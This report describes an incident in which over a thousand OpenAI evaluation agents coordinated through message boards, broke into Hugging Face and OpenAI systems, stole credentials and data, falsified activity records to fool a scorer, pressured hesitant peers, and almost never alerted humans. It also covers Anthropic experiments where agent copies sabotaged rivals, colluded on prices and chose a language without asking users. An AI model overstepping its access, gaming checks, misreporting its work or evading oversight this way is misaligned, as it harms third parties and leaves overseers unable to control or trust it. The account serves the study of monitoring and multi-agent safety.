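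OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that evening. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' saved files and contacted the company about replacing them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Both companies had been investigating the same incident, OpenAI as its source and Hugging Face as its target. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

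### Division of labour

The group had coordinators, but none controlled all of it. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a second agent with the same task arrived. It had a much larger budget left, so the founder sent it a file of findings and handed over the work. Wijk and colleagues give the successor's reasoning as "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". The successor then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active.

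Its influence extended beyond that tenth, because agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent can influence many others through sub-delegation even if it has spawned none.

The handover also made individual budgets less effective. OpenAI had limited how much work each agent could do before it stopped. The founder could use its budget on research and leave the results to an agent with more budget left, so the project could continue after any one agent had finished.

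Most of the early projects targeted the scoring program. Some agents tried to replace their assigned programs with easier versions, while others maintained the group's internet access or shared files. Some also falsified parts of their own activity records, though every case the investigators found was a small test. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents took particular roles, or "lanes", such as looking for credentials. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY assigned many of them their lanes. The successor played a smaller part. It sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's machines and the ones that hosted its task, and apparently lost interest when they found none.

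The agents worked out rules as they went. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a team had stored a file that only the file's owner, agent B, was supposed to replace. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Another member, D, looked up how long the team had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

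Other conventions spread by imitation. One agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent set one up, apparently independently, and others copied it. On July 13, after an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

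These episodes may make the group look more coordinated than it was. The investigators found them with the help of agents they suspected of exaggerating the group's coordination, and the 429 signed messages are a tiny part of the total. But a few shared conventions and a place to post were enough for the handover to succeed and for 38148c's discovery to spread, regardless of how closely the group followed its own rules.

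### Volunteers and quarrels

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. An agent might have to crash the program it was supposed to attack, for example, to see what the system would load in its place. If that turned up nothing useful, the agent had almost certainly failed its task.

The successor assigned some long-running agents to recruit others. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to take the risk. Many recruits were easier to persuade because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way. One message approved an experiment if the volunteer would accept "permadeath".

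On July 9, an agent agreed to try something that might restart its environment and report back. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the test. The group became more careful about that kind of experiment but kept recruiting.

Some agents hesitated. One promised to sacrifice its task, then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The first appears to have given in. A third agent still had a very large budget and wondered whether stopping early was worth it. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed.

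The agent that first proposed one of these experiments was less willing to risk its own task. It had suggested that agents leave behind small programs that would report how the scoring worked once the agents had finished. It set one up for itself but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer, having decided that the risk of failing was too high.

Agents also had more ordinary quarrels over shared machines. During the attack, one set of agents kept sending automatic updates that blocked another team's queue, and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces the blocked team's complaint. Another agent told everyone to hold off, then found that somebody had changed its team's shared code. It suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and wanted to reverse the change and post a veto.

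The veto rule was weak because an agent could set its own deadline for objections. One agent announced a fairly risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds and went ahead when no other agent objected.

### Objections, and the silence towards humans

Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded OpenAI had intended the attack. Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

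The clearest refusal came from an agent that saw signs of another agent's attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay out of it. A second agent held a key that let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either, but kept exploring with credentials it had no right to use.

In another case, an agent found email credentials in the environment it was using at Modal and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. The objector's name was 38148C, so it was apparently the same agent that had found the login keys and opened the way into Hugging Face.

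Nobody has a reliable count of refusals. At most a tenth of the agents on the board at the height of the attack failed to join in quickly, and some of those may have been busy with something else. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought an action at Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then pressured it by posting "GO" and setting a hard deadline of six minutes.

Alerting a human was rarer still. The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it, and none that tried. Some dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. One agent found an exposed private key and called for urgent action, but only on the message board. The search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to spot relevant passages, so it could have missed a few cases,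 but reporting would still look rare unless it missed a great many.

### The damage

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle users' datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They collected keys to databases, cloud accounts, code and the company's internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took users' private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one account. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

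The agents also changed code in one private repository, but according to OpenAI the change never reached Hugging Face's live product. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. It also checked the software it distributes and found nothing wrong. Many other companies download models from Hugging Face, so a hidden change could have spread to them. Hugging Face was still checking for effects on partners and customers when it published these findings on July 16.

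After the attack, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen keys, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) says the company rebuilt about a third of its systems. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include this figure, so the claim needs better support.

Two other organisations had smaller roles. The agents took over the Modal customer's environment, but Modal says its own platform remained secure. They also stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that company beyond the misuse of the account.

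OpenAI's own losses went beyond the July 4 outage. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine how far the agents had got into OpenAI's or Hugging Face's systems. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack. It found one more version still running and shut that down on July 29.

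## Why the OpenAI agents acted as they did, and how the case is read

OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' training and evaluation runs to find out where the behaviour had come from. It names four patterns that contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

### Cheating that paid off in training

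If the score depends only on the result, reinforcement learning strengthens successful cheating along with skill. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the testing interface, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. In its written reasoning, it briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The copied answer earned a high reward.

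Broken tasks had a similar effect. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, took control of the machine and changed the time. It also got a reward. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says it can't catch them all at the scale of its training. A model that meets enough of them learns that looking for workarounds when the normal tools fail earns rewards.

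This kind of probing became more common during part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The message boards may have spread in the same way. According to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a model that completed a task in May after using the first board became more likely to join another later.

Rewarded cheating during training is a plausible cause, but OpenAI says only that it "may have contributed". A better test would train a second copy of the model without the rewarded cheating and give both copies the same evaluation, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. It also points out that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable behavior in training, because developers often want an agent to find shortcuts.

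### Tasks that could not be solved

The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 exercises but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The number of impossible exercises may be higher. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the flaw the agent is told to use. That would be at least 269 exercises. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models must have obtained about 70 or more of the "solved" flags in some other way.

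OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and participation in the board tended to rise with reasoning effort. This is probably partly because an agent that runs for days has more chances to find a message board. But the agent that founded the main board did not ask for help until seven hours after it discovered that it could create folders in the store, so with a smaller reasoning budget it might never have asked.

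Agents given an impossible task did not always join the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 participants were at most about 6% of them. If OpenAI spread the agents evenly over the exercises, at least 4,400 had an unsolved exercise, and most of those did not join.

### Habits from working in teams

In some training tasks, OpenAI gives its models a tool for starting sub-agents and exchanging information with them. The models learn that working together helps. OpenAI believes they then applied this lesson in settings where they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone.

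In the rare cases of unauthorised communication that OpenAI found in training, an agent typically left a note in a shared place, either as a reminder to itself or to test the system. A second agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present and started using the same place to collaborate. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly level during the training run OpenAI examined, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

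OpenAI's evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the main model learned the habit from the earlier message boards, which were running while it was in training. If so, closing off shared storage during training might be enough to fix the problem. If the model instead learned the habit from permitted teamwork, OpenAI has to change how it trains teams.

### Goals from other agents

Most agents that joined the attack seem to have had their own test scores in mind, though OpenAI also cites evidence that agents took on one another's goals, such as the agent that dropped its objections after another posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. Of these, 97 expressed interest in learning about or accessing the scoring program, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier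 attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

Some agents nevertheless did work that could only benefit others. One, which left behind a program to report on the scorer, noted that the results were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." The agents also influenced each other through the information they shared, and one item on the board was badly wrong.

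### The check that OpenAI never ran

Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags from public information, and that any agent could therefore calculate the answer to its own task. Another agent later found that a calculated flag matched a real one. From then on, the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks.

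The agents reasonably concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and catch them if they used anything but the specified flaw. Their instructions said they would fail for doing so, and ExploitGym's published paper describes a second check on how an agent obtained its flag. However, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the flag.

Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their records. They now wanted to make it look as if they had captured the flag properly and to hide that they had already seen it. These aims motivated the group's early projects and its interest in Hugging Face. The agents could not learn from experience that they were mistaken, because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted its answer. OpenAI concludes that this work did not improve their scores.

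A rule meant to prevent cheating thus gave the agents a reason to learn to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had falsified the record of what a command did. In the cases they saw, the agents did this to fool the automated scorer rather than a person.

### OpenAI's tests after the fact

The July agents ran without most of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into surrounding systems while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a finished product. Its technical report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to that of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another. The report describes the experiments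 as preliminary and doesn't name the model tested.

Safeguards that make each agent a hundred times less likely to break into other systems may still not be enough when there are so many agents. If one agent in ten would do so without the safeguards, one in a thousand still would with them, or about 20 out of 20,000. A single agent's request for ideas was enough to start the main board.

OpenAI also ran some of the July transcripts through auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The filters on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the ExploitGym work, but an evaluation of hacking ability can't run if a filter blocks the hacking.

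The most encouraging result concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which means the alert would have come by the early hours of July 10.

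These tests are weaker evidence than a trial done in advance, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. To review past runs, it improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the current system includes those improvements, the tests partly use examples that helped shape it.

Replaying an attack also doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one run in a hundred, 20,000 agents would produce 200 false alarms for staff to check. Nor does a replay show how agents would react to being blocked, and the July agents were very good at looking for ways around obstacles. Above all, a replay doesn't test how staff respond to alerts. On June 27, an alert led staff to the earlier message board, and they let the evaluation continue.

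A proper trial would first finalize the monitor's design. A separate team would then hide unfamiliar kinds of misconduct among ordinary runs while the usual staff were on duty, and record the misses, the false alarms and how many minutes it took someone to stop the agents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has announced changes to its security, monitoring and training:

- It removed the shared package store from its research sandboxes. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to search for gaps.
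- It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in its newer Astra class, this covers all other use with tools as well.
- It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false.
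- It is training models to recognise broken tasks and to ask for clarification or stop safely. Other exercises teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions, even if they find exposed passwords or meet persuasive agents.
- It is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident and who can stop or restart a run.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company published its findings on August 26.

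The 30-minute rule most directly addresses the mistake of June 27, because staff now need a good reason to let the agents continue. If notification and the decision each took the full half hour, the agents would have about an hour. The July board took three hours to attract 53 agents, so stopping them within an hour would probably have been soon enough, provided the monitor detected the first messages. The rule still depends on somebody answering, but OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody does.

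Safe stopping looks harder to get right because the grader has to distinguish impossible tasks from very difficult ones. Even ExploitGym's developers can only estimate how many of its tasks are impossible. If the grader is too lenient, models could learn to declare difficult tasks broken, which would be another form of reward hacking.

### How far the outside investigation could check this

The main check on OpenAI's account is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and its findings depended heavily on how much access they got. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 during their second visit, in early August. To find out how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could initially find the agent that wrote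 the message for only three of these.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and six more to a likely author. They discovered the successful falsification of records, one of their most serious findings, only on this third visit, and would have missed it if they had stopped after the planned two days.

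Even with six days on site, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, paid for with about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. These AI readers could be too charitable. In one case, one of the OpenAI agents had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

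OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of ExploitGym. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's response, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to 13. The review period officially began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they couldn't test, for example, whether it would have behaved better on solvable tasks.

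OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, and it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment beyond the credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

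Critics object that the investigation was not independent enough, because OpenAI helped set the questions, controlled the data and could decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some want compulsory investigations instead. The objection matters most for findings about what in training caused the agents' behavior, because that evidence comes only from OpenAI. It matters less for what happened on the board, because to hide a large part of the agents' activity there, OpenAI would have had to withhold the matching messages as well as the transcripts.

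The narrow scope left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which still has no independent account, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. In September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June and used it as another message board. OpenAI had described the Hugging Face attack as "an outlier scenario", but the wiki edits make at least the unauthorised communication look less exceptional.

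### Cotra's warning and Newport's doubts

Speaking for herself, Cotra has since gone further than the joint report. She considers the attack a major warning, and possibly the last one this clear. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days to undermine the scoring and hide what they had done. She considers this more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover that begins inside the AI company. After another jump of this kind, agents might try to run a hidden operation there, disable the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models. She expects agents to be able to set up such an operation by about early 2027.

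Several facts support her concern. A new board appeared two days after OpenAI erased the old one, agents handed work to successors, and on July 19 a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents left behind. But Wijk and colleagues found only rare and fairly weak signs that the July agents tried to hide from people, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They were mostly trying to get a passing score, and in the period under review they never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She may well be right about that, but nobody has a way to measure "halfway" to a takeover, and her forecast assumes that another large jump will follow the last one.

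Newport thinks the case is much less mysterious. In July, he argued in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* that such systems were designed to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers, and he blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?* he stressed that the system had reportedly run for days without anyone checking on it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes a similar view in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

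The evidence on supervision largely supports Newport and Khlaaf. OpenAI left a shared store open to agents it meant to isolate, ran no chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations and didn't act on early warnings. Newport's account of the swarm is less convincing. No main loop created the July group, whereas he describes one that starts secondary loops to keep its prompts short. The agents also did more than the evaluation asked, since their instructions limited each to one specified flaw in one target.

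Newport also doubts that the agents' written reasoning reveals their motives. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps because this tends to improve its answers. He cites studies in which models gave plausible reasons that may have had nothing to do with how they reached their answers. In his view, presenting selected excerpts as signs of malicious intent borders on "research malpractice".

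This is a good reason to be careful with the finding about the 97 agents, because an AI reader classified them by what they had written. The same caution applies to their expressions of ethical doubt or loyalty to the group. But some of the reasoning can be checked against actions. The agent that judged its experiment on the scorer too risky did delete it before submitting. Agents that already had their flags kept working for days, which makes very little sense unless they expected a second check. None of this requires the agents to be conscious or to feel malice.

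Poor supervision and badly trained models can both be causes. A company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but still considers the incident a case of misaligned AI.

The practical disagreement is over how long better supervision would be enough. It might well have been enough in July, because the agents described their plans in plain words and their falsified records were crude tests that investigators could spot. Cotra worries about agents that get better at hiding their plans and falsifying records, because a supervisor who relies on the same records could miss them.

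## Anthropic's experiments on groups of identical agents

Controlled experiments can compare different models, or agents with and without a message board, on a smaller scale than the OpenAI attack, which nobody can rerun. On August 13, 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic published experiments in which copies of the same Claude model worked together, competed or got in each other's way. The models ranged from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest, to Mythos 5, the most capable.

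### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that each worked alone on an assigned part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. The searches differed in scope, however. The independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and the cooperating agents found roughly half of their flaws elsewhere. If only flaws in the core directories are counted, the cooperating agents used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers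 the two methods comparable on this basis. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the independent agents found only 21 flaws.

So a good part of the advantage came from the freedom to look where flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done just as well, or they might all have searched the same easy files. Anthropic doesn't report testing this, so we can't tell how much talking helped apart from choosing where to look.

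Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That seems generous, because the independent agents added only 9 flaws to the cooperating group's 266. With the 6.5 million tokens the independent agents used, the cooperating group would have found about 64 more at its roughly constant rate, though perhaps not in code as important as the core directories.

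The result may also understate what cooperation adds to a real attack. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson points out that many agents can act before defenders respond, and that one agent can tell another which type of flaw to look for. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. The July attack fits this view, since one agent found login keys that everyone on the board could then use.

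### Building things together

When agents search for flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where the parts have to fit together. Some groups organised themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces made little sense.

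The agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged a high share of their changes while also working on each other's files. Sonnet 5 is not the most capable of these models, so capability alone doesn't explain the result.

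The different prompts hardly mattered. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post on the experiments, argues plausibly that the chief executive failed because the role came with no power to cancel work or control budgets.

A clear way to measure progress may matter more than how the agents are organised. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents running on Opus 4.6, one of the two models that did worst at merging. Over two weeks and for just under $20,000, they wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that could build the Linux operating system. They had no orchestrator and no way to send messages. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose a different one. Carlini put most of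 his effort into the tests the agents used to find what still failed, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a game is fun.

### Copies make the same choice

When 30 agents started at the same time in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half chose either a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then hit similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

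Copies of a model differ only in their context and the software around them, and in these experiments both were nearly the same for every agent. People given the same instructions would still have different memories, training and tastes.

A shared title is harmless, but the same tendency can do harm in other settings. Anthropic had agents that could talk to one another play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents settled on the same strategy, all betrayed one another at the same time, and lost much of their reward.

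In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They started background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Ten programs at that rate would send that many requests in less than two and a quarter hours. Asking often is sensible for a single agent, but when every agent does it, none gains an advantage and the requests clog the system.

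Carlini saw the same thing in ordinary engineering. His agents worked well while they had hundreds of separate tests to fix. Compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. More agents didn't help until he had an established compiler build most of the Linux files and left a random selection to the agents' compiler, so that each agent hit different bugs.

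Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on shared rules, but whether that helps depends on the agents' goals. In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, sellers in this game undercut one another until the price falls to cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

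When Anthropic removed direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic describes as collusion. This is weaker evidence because perfect competition would also produce identical prices. Matching shows collusion only if the prices stayed well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't give the price level for this version.

### Why ten copies are not ten checks

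Suppose the city official has three agents check the claim that Stockholm has abolished its road charge. If each agent gets such a question wrong 11.5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about 0.15% of the time (0.115³). This sort of calculation, which people often have in mind when they add agents as a safeguard, fails if the agents make the same mistakes.

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how often copies of the same model are wrong together. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, and assigned each player one of two hidden conventions for what a hint meant. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and tried to infer each player's convention. For players who had received a hint, and so had given the models some evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11.5% of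 the time. Three copies were all wrong 9% of the time, about 60 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

This can be turned into an effective number of observers, *k*, by asking how many independent observers would fail together equally often:

0.115^k = 0.09, so k = ln 0.09 / ln 0.115 ≈ 1.11

Three copies of Opus 5.5 were therefore equivalent to barely more than one observer, while three copies of the weaker GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64. GPT-5.4-mini's individual error rate was 32%, nearly three times that of Opus 5.5, but its copies all failed together in 16% of cases, less than twice as often as copies of Opus 5.5 did. Better models seem to make fewer of the scattered mistakes that another copy might catch, which leaves mostly the mistakes that every copy makes. Longer reasoning didn't help, since Opus 5.5 at maximum effort used 13 times as many tokens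 per answer and three copies were equivalent to 1.10 observers.

Mixing models helped somewhat. In teams drawn from four different Claude models, every member was wrong 7.5% of the time, even though the members were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5. Mixing can't remove the larger cause of shared errors, which is that some cases are hard for every model. People share errors too. In three large datasets of human judgements, three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

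Majority votes have a similar ceiling. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies. If *n* is the number of voters and γ the correlation between their errors, then

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent voters, and adding more can't raise that number above ten. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items and had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

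Knowing the correlation can still be useful in practice. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models. Even a very large committee keeps making some errors, but the fitted model can help in choosing how many votes to require when a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection.

Shared errors aren't always bad, either. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If one checks the other's work, the pair fails only when both are wrong, which happens in 4% of cases with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. But if the official's report needs both agents to be right, it fails in 36% of cases with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. So copies are a particularly poor choice for checking each other, and content filters that run on the same model as the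 agent have the same problem.

### A lying scout and a buried fact

Agents in a group also have to decide which of the others to believe. In one of Anthropic's tests, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could work this out because the false reports eventually contradicted the honest ones.

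Newer models did better as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The test was fairly easy because three honest scouts contradicted a single liar that never adapted. If an agent reads ten web pages copied from one false source, the pages won't contradict each other.

A second test required agents to listen to a minority. Anthropic gave four agents facts about a choice between two options, such as whom to hire. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran the test 400 times per model.

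Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models were right 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups fail in much the same way, by discussing what everyone already knows. So in a system of sub-agents, splitting up the evidence can do more harm than good if one agent could have read it all. An orchestrator that collects only conclusions would be especially likely to miss the decisive fact.

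Anthropic notes that making agents generally more or less trusting would improve results on one test and worsen them on the other. A more suspicious agent would resist the liar but might also dismiss the one colleague with the crucial fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that better judgement can help with each. Its groups still failed about 15% of the time at a task that was almost trivial for a single agent.

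### Three agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment, Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to the same Python program, which was running on a shared machine. It told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. Each copy had administrator rights, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

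With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up.

In others, the agents worked out that their rivals simply had different orders. They apologised, removed the hostile code and asked for a human to step in. An agent on Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had hidden.

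The results differed sharply by model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

That figure understates how forceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its runs, and some of Mythos Preview's, an agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done, and Anthropic counted the outcome as a truce. A later reversal doesn't change the fact that the agent used force, and on a live system the damage might not be reversible. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

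The truce category covers any settlement that all three agents accepted, whether they stopped and asked a person or decided the matter themselves. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent proposed an objective test partly because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and politely abandoned their tasks.

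*The Agents Called a Truce* rightly objects that two of the three users then got nothing they had asked for, and that no user had agreed to the contest. The agents had no authority to choose the language and should have stopped and asked. The 98% figure doesn't show how often they did.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reading

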